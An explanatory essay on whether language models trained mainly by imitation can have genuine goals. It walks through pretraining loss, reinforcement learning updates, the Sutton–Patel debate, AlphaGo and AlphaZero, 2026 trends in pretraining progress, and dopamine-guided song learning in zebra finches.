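# Whether language models trained mainly by imitation can acquire genuine goals and a sense of better and worse outcomes

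## How language models are trained, and what the dispute is about

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (usually a word or part of one) and writes by drawing from those probabilities. Most of what it can do comes from learning to predict text that people wrote. Researchers disagree over whether a system that learns this way can have goals, and with them a standard that makes one outcome better than another. One side holds that a predictor of text has no goal, so there is no right thing for it to say. The other holds that human writing is full of people pursuing goals, that a good enough predictor learns this pattern, and that later training can build on it.

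The best-known form of the first view comes from *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award. Sutton argued that building language models without a goal is the wrong place to start. Patel replied that imitation gives a model a sensible first guess at how to approach a problem, which is right some of the time, and that training on results can take over from there.

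Some of this disagreement is about what "language model" refers to. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes the network produced by the first stage of training from the products people use, which have been through several more stages. A claim can be true of the network but false of the products.

### Pretraining

The first and longest stage is pretraining, which *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes. Developers start with a network whose internal numbers (its weights) are random. They feed it a stretch of text, and at each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. A formula scores how well it predicted the token that came next, and an algorithm adjusts all the weights slightly to make this text more probable. Developers repeat this over a very large body of text, hoping that the patterns the network learns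 will also apply to text it has not seen.

The score is the loss, and lower is better. For a single token it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next:

loss = −ln p(next token)

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model assigns "chocolate" a probability of 0.6 after "I really like", the loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. A probability of 0.9 would give a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 would give 2.30. The loss for a whole text is the average over its tokens. If the model had assigned "really" 0.05 and "like" 0.4, the three losses would be 3.00, 0.92 and 0.51, and the average would be about 1.47. Developers also call this average the cross-entropy or the log-perplexity. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, and Greene points out that it is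 then the length to which the model could compress the text, so a model that predicts a text better can also compress it further.

The formula contains the writer's next token and the model's probability for it, and nothing else. It has no term for whether the sentence is true, or whether it helped anyone. If a web page gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, the model lowers its loss on that page by expecting "Sydney". (It may still know better: on most pages the correct answer follows, and the context helps to tell the two kinds of page apart.)

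This training produces a base model, which Lin describes as an approximation to how language continues in any given context, as opposed to a table of stored replies. A base model is awkward to talk to. Given a question, it may answer or it may continue with more questions, because people also write lists of questions.

### Supervised fine-tuning

To get a model that answers instructions, developers collect example instructions, each with a good response, and train on those. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, uses the same loss as before, now computed on the tokens of the example response, and updates the same weights. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) points out that both stages fit the model to a fixed dataset from outside. Supervised fine-tuning is therefore still imitation, but of a narrower and better-behaved set of writers, and some of the examples are now generated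 by other models.

Lin argues that this stage and the training on human feedback that follows it both change the base model itself, adding new regularities to the same weights that hold its knowledge and skills. Two assistants built from one base model can therefore behave quite differently.

### Training on reward

The remaining stages use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries actions and training makes those that earned more reward more likely. The debate about goals uses RL terms throughout.

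A *policy* is the rule by which a system picks an action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probabilities. A *reward* is a number measuring how well the system just did. A *value function* is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation. A chess program uses one to estimate whether it is ahead long before the game ends. For a half-written proof, a value function would estimate the chance that the finished proof is correct.

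The chocolate sentence shows how an RL update differs from a pretraining update. Suppose that after "I really like" the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "chocolate", 0.3 to "spinach", and 0.1 to all other tokens combined. In pretraining, the next word in the text is "chocolate", so the target is 1 for "chocolate" and 0 for everything else. One training step changes the raw scores behind the probabilities in proportion to the gap between the target and the prediction. The score for "chocolate" rises in proportion to 0.4 (1 minus 0.6), while the score for "spinach" falls in proportion to 0.3 and the other scores fall in proportion to a combined 0.1.

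In RL, the model draws a token from its own probabilities instead of taking it from a text, and a scoring rule gives that token a reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for a vegetable and 0 for anything else, and the model draws "spinach". The simplest RL rule uses the same arithmetic as imitation training, but with the drawn token in place of the writer's, and multiplies the whole step by the reward. "Spinach" goes up by 0.7, "chocolate" goes down by 0.6, and the rest go down by 0.1. If the model had drawn "chocolate", the reward of 0 would have changed nothing. Practical versions first subtract the average reward, here 0.3, so that drawing "chocolate" counts as −0.3 and the model becomes less likely to draw it again.

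The pretraining update pushes the model towards what the writer did, and the RL update pushes it towards what scored well. The two are otherwise nearly identical. If every token that a human wrote earned a reward of 1, and the model learned from those tokens instead of the ones it sampled, the RL rule would reduce to pretraining. Patel relies on this similarity when he describes next-token prediction as RL over a very short horizon. But pretraining has no equivalent of a zero reward, because it pushes the model fully towards every token the writer wrote.

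Two more features of RL matter to the dispute. First, the model usually writes an entire answer before it receives any reward, so hundreds or thousands of tokens are scored together, and a token can become more likely because of what it led to. Second, RL can only strengthen what the model produces. If "spinach" had started with a probability of one in a billion, the model would almost never have produced it, and RL would have had almost no chance to strengthen it. This is why Patel cares so much about the first guess that imitation supplies.

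### Where the reward comes from

*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists the methods that now follow pretraining: supervised fine-tuning, RL from human feedback (RLHF), and RL with verifiable rewards. The last two differ mainly in who or what scores the model's outputs.

In RLHF, the model answers a set of prompts, and people compare answers and mark the one they prefer. Asking a person about every answer would be far too slow, so developers usually train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Its prediction serves as the reward, and training again updates the language model's weights.

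In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Sutton object that raters judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, as when someone marks a cake recipe as good without tasting the cake. They contrast this with grounded reward, which measures what an action caused in the world, and they expect a model that learns only from raters to stop improving once its raters can no longer recognise a better answer. They also complain that RLHF side-stepped value functions by replacing machine estimates with human experts. This is slightly overstated, because PPO, the algorithm in many early RLHF systems, does train a value estimate alongside the policy. However, that estimate serves only to steady the updates, and the finished assistant does not normally use it when it writes.

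RL with verifiable rewards replaces the rater with a program. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a programming job with tests, and the program marks the attempt. Nobody has to show the model a good solution. Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, a system for formal mathematics that began with around a hundred thousand human-written proofs and generated a hundred million more by working against a proof checker. For language models, the tasks are often set in environments, which are small simulated workplaces where the model can run code and use tools. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, call these environments central to how the leading labs train models. They cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year.

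Once training ends, a model's weights stay fixed, so use does not change the underlying behaviour it learned in training, which is one of Sutton's complaints. A product built on the model can feed the results of its actions back in as new text, and Lin notes that this loop can work as a decision-making controller even though each step is still next-token prediction.

### How far "mainly by imitation" still fits

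A model is trained mainly by imitation if most of its training is pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, as was the case for models up to 2023. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* attributes much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining. Developers then turned to large amounts of reinforcement learning (RL) on top of a pretrained model.

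At first, this RL took little computation compared with pretraining. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU hours for the RL on R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts that at 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. In June 2025, the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis still described the labs' spending on RL as generally small next to pretraining.

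At least one developer has since reversed the proportion. *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that Cursor, which makes a code editor, scaled up RL twentyfold on the same pretrained model, and that training after pretraining used more computation than pretraining itself. For Composer 2.5, from May 2026, Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* cites a company graphic that attributes about 85% of the total computation to Cursor's own additional training and RL. That 85% includes more imitation, because Cursor first continued pretraining on a large dataset of code, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor starts from another company's base model and builds for one purpose, so its figures are a poor guide to the split at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

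Two papers reach different conclusions about how the share of the training budget spent on reinforcement learning (RL) should change as the budget grows. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a study of small models, concludes that RL's share should grow. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), which uses a simplified mathematical model of the training stages, finds that the best share for RL rises and then falls, with pretraining always getting the largest share.

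A training stage's share of the computation can be very different from its share of the resulting ability, and OpenAI's models are an example. In November 2026 the company published the log-perplexity of its base models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that this measure barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and infers that OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from later training and the shift to models that reason at length before answering. SemiAnalysis reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series were all built on the same base model, GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably took less total training computation than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better at useful tasks such as coding and search.

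Progress in prediction then sped up again. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fit two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and find that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. In the earlier example, a typical probability of 0.6 for the right token would rise to about 0.61 after a year at the old rate and to about 0.70 after a year at the new one. The exact ratio is uncertain, because the set of held-out code is small and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in the curve is a measurement artefact.

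In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), holds that the other methods in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that training a predictor has already produced. This can be consistent with the three flat years, since RL could account for most of the improvement between 2023 and 2025 while most of the ability still rested on a base model that had hardly changed. It is harder to put a percentage on either, because heavier RL, more computation when answering, and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another, as Epoch AI notes, and how much ability RL creates is itself in dispute.

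It is fair to say that the leading models of 2026 acquired their knowledge and first habits mainly by imitation. It is doubtful that imitation accounts for most of the computation used in their training, and it was not the main difference between the models of late 2025 and GPT-4. Sutton's argument applies most directly to the base model. When Patel pressed him on systems that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad after RL, Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof in mathematics, but denied that this carries over to the physical world, where consequences have to be learned.

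## The argument that a goal must come before learning

Sutton granted that a system working on a mathematical proof can have a goal, because people have given it one. His objection is to what comes before that point. In the September 2025 interview with Patel, he borrowed a definition from the computer scientist John McCarthy, on which intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. A system without goals, he said, merely behaves. His argument against language models came out in pieces over several exchanges. Put in order, the steps are:

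1. A system that keeps learning during its life must have some way, in the ordinary course of events, to tell whether what it did was right.
2. Only a goal provides this. In RL, the right action is the one that earns reward. Without a goal there are various things to say, and none of them is the right one.
3. Predicting the next token is not a goal, because it changes nothing in the world. The tokens arrive whatever the system predicts.
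4. Prior knowledge is a first belief about some truth that the system can check later. Where there is no ground truth, there is nothing for the belief to be about.
5. A text predictor therefore has no standard of better and worse, and what it has learned is not real prior knowledge on which later learning could build.

Suppose someone asks a base model how to thaw a frozen pipe. It might suggest a hairdryer or a blowtorch, since people have written both answers and pretraining has taught it roughly how often they write each. What happens to the pipe afterward will not change the model, whereas an RL system with the goal of getting the water running would learn from the result.

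### Who has to have the standard

Sutton told Patel that language models try to get by without "a goal or a sense of better or worse". This could mean that the training process lacks a standard, that the designers lack a goal, or that the finished system has no standard of its own. Sutton does not distinguish these claims, and the steps of his argument support some better than others.

Training needs some measure by which one set of weights is better than another, because without one the algorithm would have no direction in which to adjust them. Steps 1 and 2, read as points about learning in general, support this requirement. But pretraining already meets it, because the loss ranks any two predictors of the same text.

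Designers need a goal in the sense that somebody has to decide what the system is for. Sutton calls the reward function arbitrary. In chess it is winning, and for a squirrel it may have to do with nuts. His complaint about starting in the wrong place is advice to designers. Step 4 gives it some support, since designers who have not decided what counts as success cannot tell whether human data is helping. But developers of language models usually have decided this. For example, they may want a system that writes working code, and use prediction as a means to get it. Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, compares Sutton's objection to telling someone who is pasteurising milk to stop boiling it because people will drink it cold.

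Sutton's plainest statement that the system itself must hold the standard came in a lecture at MIT in May 2026, where he said, "An intelligent agent has to be able to tell herself that it's doing well" (The Tech, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, 2026). Step 1 supports this demand, because once the system is out in the world, no designer is there to score it with a loss formula. Step 3 rules out the prediction score as the standard.

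Training on reward does not guarantee such a standard either. Something outside the policy, such as the rules of chess or a program that runs tests, determines the reward. Training produces a policy that tends to do what earned reward, and this policy need not contain the reward formula any more than a base model contains the loss formula. In Sutton's account, an agent uses its value function to tell how it is doing. When a chess player captures a piece, the estimated chance of winning goes up, and the rise immediately reinforces the move that led to it. This is temporal-difference learning, which Sutton helped to invent. By that test, a history of training towards a goal is not enough, because the system must also keep a running estimate of its own progress and use it.

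### How much learning needs a goal

Patel accepts that frozen weights are a serious defect. He adds to Sutton's case that most of the computation used on a language model goes to running it after training, when it learns nothing. He thinks the repair might be fairly simple. Models already adapt within a conversation, and a future model might fine-tune itself through a tool call. He is agnostic about whether this would work, and researchers have told him that the most naive version, fine-tuning on everything the model observes, works badly.

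But step 1 applies only to systems that have to keep learning, and a frozen model does not keep learning. A person who can no longer form new memories still wants to eat. Similarly, a model without continual learning cannot improve by its own standard once it is in use, but it could still have one.

Sutton's own description of an agent raises a bigger problem for step 2. His agent includes a transition model, which predicts the consequences of actions. The model learns from what happens next, and reward is only a small part of what it learns about. Patel had worried that reward carries too little information to teach a new employee everything about a job. According to his essay, a pass-or-fail result carries about one bit, even if the attempt ran to tens of thousands of tokens. Sutton answered that agents learn from all their data. If most of what an agent learns comes from predicting what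 will happen and then checking, most of its learning needs no goal, though it does need one when it has to choose what to do.

Predicting and then looking is also a fair description of pretraining, as Patel said at the time. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, so it is an action and not a prediction about the world. But less than a minute later, while arguing that prediction is not a goal, he described tokens as things that "come at you" and that you do not influence.

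Each description is right for a different stage of a model's development and use. During pretraining, the tokens come from outside and the network does not act, but it has a ground truth for every token and changes with every error. In use, the tokens are actions, and no error changes the weights. So the missing influence in step 3 applies to pretraining, and the missing ground truth in step 4 applies mostly to use. Sutton could reply that this separation is the problem, since an animal predicts, acts and learns all at once. That is a reasonable objection to the design, but it does not show that nothing learned in pretraining can count as knowledge in use.

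Another reason he discounts the first period is that a model of what people say is not a model of what happens. The two overlap more than he allows. To predict the next word after "I left the milk out for a week in July and it", a network has to predict something about milk. But it learns about milk second-hand, and only from what people bothered to write down.

### Prediction as a game one token long

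When Sutton asked what goal a language model has, Patel answered "next token prediction", and then conceded that this is not a goal about the external world. His essay has a better version. Imitation learning, he writes there, is RL with a very short horizon: each episode lasts one token, and the model earns reward according to how well it predicted the true one. We can write this as

reward at position t = ln p(token t, given the tokens before it)

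Summed over a text, this reward is the total loss with the sign reversed, so a network that maximises the reward also minimises the loss. Patel is right that pretraining scores every guess.

In next-token training, the network's guess has no effect on the next situation. Whether it gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.6 or 0.1, the next token in the text is the same. RL researchers call this a contextual bandit problem, because the choice affects the score but not what comes next. Each episode is one token long, so accepting a worse score now can never lead to a better one later. AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program, could make that trade in chess. Sutton told Patel how much he admired it for giving up material and waiting a long time for the positional advantage to pay off.

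Step 3 therefore holds for pretraining, but it concerns only the score, not what a network must contain to score well. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to this kind of inference. He granted that an architecture built around continual learning might be better, but accused Sutton of a sort of essentialism, in which language models can never do something because they lack some ingredient, even when people point to a model doing it. Patel makes a similar point about "world models". If nobody may apply the term to what a language model has learned, he argues, then the term refers to a training process rather than an ability.

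This is a good reply to Sutton's claim that language models are not intelligent. McCarthy's definition does not specify whose goals an intelligent system must be able to achieve, and an accountant who files a client's tax return achieves the client's goal. It is a weaker reply to the demand that the system hold its own standard, because success on tasks that other people set and mark is weak evidence of what the system would do if nobody were marking.

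### Human knowledge as a starting point

On step 4, Patel concedes that what a human was likely to say is not ground truth. But he thinks imitation obviously helps a model learn from ground truth afterwards. Developers have used RL to train models that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and write whole working applications, and he thinks they could not have done this without starting from a model trained by imitation.

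Some rough arithmetic shows why. Suppose the answer to a problem is a particular string of 50 tokens, and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000. An untrained network that picks each token uniformly at random will produce that string about once in 10^250 attempts. In practice many other strings would also be correct, but far too few to change the conclusion. By contrast, a base model that solves the problem once in 100 attempts has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, and RL can then make that success more likely.

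What a model learns by imitation can serve as prior knowledge, in Sutton's sense of a first belief about the truth, even if the ground truth comes later. Someone who has studied thousands of chess games without ever learning what counts as winning could still guess a strong player's next move fairly often. Once someone explains checkmate, those same guesses become quite good beliefs about how to win. This works only because the players in the records were trying to win, so a copy of their moves is already related to the goal.

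Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reached a similar position from biology. He wrote *Animals vs Ghosts*, which *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts* dates to 1 October 2025, in response to the interview. Karpathy agrees with Sutton that animals hardly ever learn from labelled examples, but he denies that they start from nothing. Evolution lets a baby zebra run within minutes of birth, which it could not do if it had to begin with random muscle movements. Developers will not rerun evolution, but they have a great many documents. In a passage that MarketNews reposted, Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution", one candidate solution to what he calls the cold start problem, with RL to follow.

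The comparison supports Patel on the main point, that a learner can get its starting knowledge from a process other than its own experience. It is less helpful for explaining where the standard of better and worse comes from. Consequences had already tested what a newborn zebra inherits, because evolution kept the zebras that survived. Pretraining keeps whatever resembles the text, which was tested against the world only to the extent that its writers tested it, and some of them did very little. Patel also notes that the order is reversed. Evolution made an agent that pursues rewards and can choose to imitate, whereas developers make an imitator first and then try to turn it into an agent with goals.

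According to TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025), Karpathy also concedes that today's leading models have no single clean algorithm that one could simply release into the world, and he thinks the field may be exploiting known methods too much and exploring too little.

When Patel pressed him, Sutton said that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad". He speculated that researchers get locked into the human-knowledge approach and then lose to people whose methods scale. This is the "bitter lesson" of his 2019 essay, that over time general methods that use more computation beat methods that build in human knowledge. Sutton therefore supports step 4 with a generalisation from the history of AI, not with logic alone. Both men use the game of Go as an example.

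### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, started with imitation. Its developers trained a network on about 30 million positions from human games until it predicted the human's next move 57% of the time. They then had a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself, rewarded it for winning, and used games from the improved copy to train a value function. During a match, a search program used the networks to choose which moves to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions.

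The search took its candidate moves from the original network, which copied humans, because this worked better than using the version that self-play had improved. The developers guessed that people consider a wider range of promising moves. In the program's mathematics, the probabilities that the network gives to moves are called priors. AlphaGo is therefore a counterexample to the strict form of step 4, because a network that had learned only what people do served as a prior for a system whose ground truth was winning.

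In 2017 DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which was given the rules of Go, started from random play and used no human games. After three days of training it beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to nil. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. Sutton thinks AlphaZero was better because it "did not use human knowledge but just went from experience".

The way these programs learned complicates that reading. Leaving aside a small term that keeps the weights from growing, the training loss for each position was

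loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a)

Here z is the final result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the network's estimate of that result, p(a) is the probability that the network gave to move a, and π(a) is the share of its effort that the search spent on that move. The first part trains the value function. (Sutton told Patel that AlphaZero used TD learning where AlphaGo had waited for final outcomes, but z is the final outcome here too. The closest thing to TD is inside the search, which revises its estimate of a position using estimates of later ones.)

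The second part is the cross-entropy loss also used in pretraining. AlphaZero's policy learned by imitating its own search, which chose better moves than the bare network because it could look ahead, apply the rules and use the value function. Each round of copying improved the network, which in turn improved the next search. Copying did no harm here because the search always played better than the network that copied it. The source of that advantage supports Sutton, though, because without a definition of winning the search would have had nothing to improve towards.

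The match between the two finished programs does not isolate the effect of human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a different network design and a simpler search. In a cleaner comparison, DeepMind trained the same new network on human games alone. This version predicted human moves better than the self-taught one, but the self-taught one was beating it within 24 hours of starting self-play. This is good evidence that imitation alone does worse than learning from results. Neither comparison tests Patel's proposal, which is imitation followed by learning from results. He points out that AlphaGo was already superhuman, and concludes that at a large enough scale human data stops helping much but does not necessarily do harm.

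According to TBPN Digest, Karpathy was unconvinced by AlphaZero as a precedent because Go is a closed game with fixed rules. Go is also unusually easy to start learning from scratch. Two players who move at random will still finish a game, and one of them will win, so a system can learn from even its first game. A random string of tokens, by contrast, almost never proves a theorem or fixes a program. Imitation solves this cold start problem for language models, but the problem hardly arises in Go, so AlphaZero's success without human data does not show that a language model could do without such data.

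### The 2026 version

By 2026 Sutton was giving the argument in a different form. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports a talk in which he described discovery as producing different options (variation), testing them (evaluation) and keeping the ones that work (selective retention). He said generative models supply plenty of variation but mostly lack evaluation, so when one of them produces a good new idea, the idea is lost because nothing identifies it as good.

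His target this time was "ordinary" generative AI, models that do not evaluate their own output while running. He named several systems he considers capable of true discovery: AlphaGo, AlphaZero, AlphaProof for formal mathematics, AlphaFold for protein structures, GT Sophy for simulated car racing and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He said they qualify because they have additional features. In most of them, the feature is clearly a way to evaluate output. A Go move makes winning more or less likely, a proof checker accepts or rejects a step, and a program passes or fails its tests.

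Claude Code is the surprising name on the list, because a pretrained language model does its thinking. The model writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. Much of the evaluation and retention happens outside the network. The compiler and the tests check the code, and the working version is saved in a file while the weights stay the same. If this counts as true discovery, "the system" must include its tools, which is a looser standard than the MIT lecture's requirement that an agent be able to tell itself how it is doing. Sutton has also accepted, at least for programming, that developers can begin with imitation and add evaluation later, which is very close to what Patel proposed in 2025.

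AlphaFold is an awkward fit for a different reason. DeepMind trained it largely on protein structures that laboratories had already measured, so it learned from examples rather than by trial and error. If it belongs on the list, that may be because its examples came from the world rather than from people's opinions about the world. Ground truth would then be what matters, and having a goal would be only one way of getting it.

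The newer argument is better than the older one because it no longer depends on whether prediction counts as a goal, and because experiments could test its claim that a plain generative model cannot distinguish its good novel outputs from its bad ones. Sutton is also less categorical about the history. At MIT he described language models as both an example of the bitter lesson and a counterexample, since they use enormous computation but depend on human knowledge. He said we will have to see whether an opposing approach supersedes them.

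### Has progress from human text slowed?

One factual claim behind the argument can already be tested. In 2025 Silver and Sutton wrote that progress from supervised learning on human data was slowing. This fairly described OpenAI at the time, since its base models had hardly improved at prediction since GPT-4. Don't Worry About the Vase dates the recovery to GPT-5.3, and Cotra and Denain, of the research organisation METR, date the start of the acceleration to February 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range for the acceleration as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

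The slowdown may have been specific to OpenAI. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer published his company's curve in response to OpenAI's, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Techkoll reports that, on METR's reading, Anthropic's loss kept falling through the years when OpenAI's was relatively flat, and also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. The two companies use different test data, so the loss values themselves are not comparable. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) attributes the bend in OpenAI's curve to the company failing to scale up pretraining for two years and then applying two years of ordinary research all at once. If that is right, the flat years are weak evidence about whether human text was running out, and the steep drop that followed may have been partly OpenAI catching up.

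Better prediction is also not quite the same as progress from *human* data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired each year's public training recipe with every year's public text collection, from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on each pairing. Better data cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The data gains came from larger web scrapes and cleverer filtering, which can bring only limited improvement when the stock of text is fixed. Leading developers now add a good deal of model-generated text, and Patel and Han did not test how much this can extend the supply. They say they have no active reason to expect a stall. Their models were tiny by current standards, and they suspect careful filtering matters less for large ones.

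"Slowing" is therefore out of date as a general statement about prediction. The related claim that learning from results adds something that prediction does not has held up much better. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI built on top of it. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to RL. Kaplan, in Techkoll's account, reports the same pattern at Anthropic, where large-scale RL greatly increased capability but barely changed loss.

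The reverse has also happened. Techkoll reports that neither of the two broad capability indices METR examined shows an acceleration matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning, and that this skill can improve when prediction does not. Both patterns suggest that the prediction score does not measure everything a model can do, but they do not support starting without imitation, because o3 was built on GPT-4o.

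### Novel and good mathematics

In December 2026, Techkoll reported that OpenAI had announced that an AI model had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. The conjecture held that any smooth four-dimensional space with the topology of a sphere is also equivalent to the ordinary sphere as a smooth space. An answer to a famous question that mathematicians had been unable to settle is both novel and good, so the result is a hard case for Sutton's joke about novelty.

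It is not evidence about imitation alone, though. Leading developers train their models heavily with RL on mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and it would be very surprising if this model were an exception. Sutton had already accepted a year earlier that a model can have a goal in mathematics. A model trained this way and working in a field with proof checkers belongs with AlphaProof on his list of exceptions, rather than with ordinary generative AI.

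It also matters who or what separated the successful proof from the failed attempts that a search normally produces: the model, its developers or a checker. In Sutton's terms, this selection is evaluation. If the model did most of it unaided, that would count against his view that language models cannot recognise their own good ideas, but if a checker did most of it, the episode would fit his account of discovery rather well.

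To find out what imitation can do by itself, researchers would have to give open problems to a base model that has had no RL and let it make many attempts. They would then need to measure separately how often a correct new proof turns up at all and how often the base model, without a checker, picks that proof out from its failures. The first would measure variation, and the second would measure the ability that Sutton's claim is about.

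## What animals and infants learn by imitation

When Patel said that children start by imitating, Sutton replied that there is "no basic animal learning process called imitation", only learning to predict and learning by trial and error. He said infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them the right movements. He accepted that they "may want to create the same sounds" as adults, but said they have no examples of the actions that produce them.

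Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 2*, accepts that people often imitate, but thinks they do it by a different mechanism from language models. Pretraining turns an observation directly into a behaviour. A person observes others through sights and sounds but acts by sending commands to muscles, and there is no simple way to translate one into the other. Byrnes argues that people imitate because they want to, and that this desire, conscious or not, always comes from reward signals in the brain. For example, you are more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does.

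### How a zebra finch learns to sing

A young male zebra finch learns his song from an adult male. *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement* (Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues, 2025) reports that he has usually memorised the song by 35 days of age and then practises until his own version settles at around 90 days. Kasdin and colleagues isolated their birds at about 47 days, so the birds had no tutor to listen to for most of the practice period. The finch is in the position Sutton described, with an example of the sound but none of the muscle movements, which he has to find by trying.

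Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, looked for a brain signal that reflects the quality of this singing. They recorded 125 neurons in 26 adult finches, in a midbrain region known for its dopamine neurons. In experiments with food or juice, dopamine neurons fire more when an animal gets more than it expected and less when it gets less. A computer played a 50-millisecond snippet of song-like sound over one chosen syllable a little under half the times a bird sang it, so that the bird heard itself as if it had sung the syllable wrong. In 17 of the neurons, firing fell by an average of 75% shortly after a distortion, and rose by 77% at the moment when a distortion could have occurred but did not.

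The snippet was bad only as a rendition of the syllable, not unpleasant in itself. When the researchers played distorted and undistorted song to birds that were not singing, these neurons responded to both in the same way. *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds* reports that noise even attracted finches to a place, although similar noise over a syllable makes them change how they sing it.

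The signal behaves roughly like the prediction errors used in RL:

error = quality of this rendition − quality expected from recent renditions

Suppose a clean syllable has quality 1 and a distorted one 0. If the computer distorts half the renditions, the bird should expect 0.5, and a clean rendition gives an error of +0.5. If it distorts only a fifth, the bird should expect 0.8, and a clean rendition gives +0.2. Gadagkar and colleagues tested this in ten birds, distorting one syllable 49% of the time and another 20%. Clean renditions raised firing by 67% and 22% respectively, close to the predicted ratio. Distorted renditions lowered firing by about 60% for both syllables, though the formula predicts a much larger drop for the rarely distorted one. In experiments with food, the firing of dopamine neurons also scales weakly with the size of a bad surprise.

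These birds were adults with finished songs, so the experiment does not show that the signal guides learning in young birds. Kasdin and colleagues measured dopamine in six juveniles as they practised 25 syllables. They scored each rendition by how close it was to the syllable's eventual adult form, compared with the 11 renditions before it. Dopamine rose after the best tenth of renditions for 24 of the 25 syllables, and fell after the worst tenth for all 25. Over the next several hundred renditions, the syllables tended to move towards the features that had come with more dopamine.

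This evidence is partly circular because it uses the bird's own adult song as the standard. If dopamine shifts a song towards the renditions that come with more of it, the adult song will end up close to those renditions, whether or not the bird copied them from anyone. But Kasdin and colleagues also found that when a bird was adding an element of the tutor's syllable to its own, renditions with that element came with more dopamine. They cite earlier experiments in which researchers stimulated dopamine release after high-pitched renditions and the birds raised their pitch. Those experiments are better evidence that dopamine causes the change.

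### How a copied song becomes a standard

The bird must compare its singing with its memory of the tutor's song to grade its practice. Gong, Duarte and colleagues propose in *Correctness is its own reward* (2025) that the same circuit holds the memory and makes the comparison. In their simulation, a network modelled on the bird's auditory forebrain hears the tutor's song and learns to predict and cancel it, until the song produces little activity. After that, strong activity during singing means that the bird's song did not match the tutor's. The researchers used this leftover activity as the error signal for a simple RL program, which learned to reproduce the song's spectrogram (its pattern of frequencies over time). They also compared four versions of the network with recordings from real finches, and one version matched well. These results show that the mechanism could work, but not that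 finches use it.

If finches do learn this way, Sutton's point that prediction is not a goal needs a qualification. The listening network has no goal, but what it learned by prediction, without reward, became the standard for later trial and error. This happened only because the researchers connected the network's errors to a learner that could act to reduce them.

In a living finch, something other than the tutor has to supply that connection. The *Place preference* paper reports that fewer than 15% of the dopamine neurons in this midbrain region project to the song system, and that these are the ones that signal song errors. A bird could hardly learn this wiring by listening. It must also be inclined to sing before it can sing well, and to vary its song so that there are different versions to select from.

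Finches also seem to be born with some guidance about what to copy. In a 2016 *Science* paper, Makoto Araki and colleagues described zebra finches raised by Bengalese finches. The young birds learned their foster parents' syllables but sang them with the silent gaps of zebra finch song, so part of the standard for their song was inborn.

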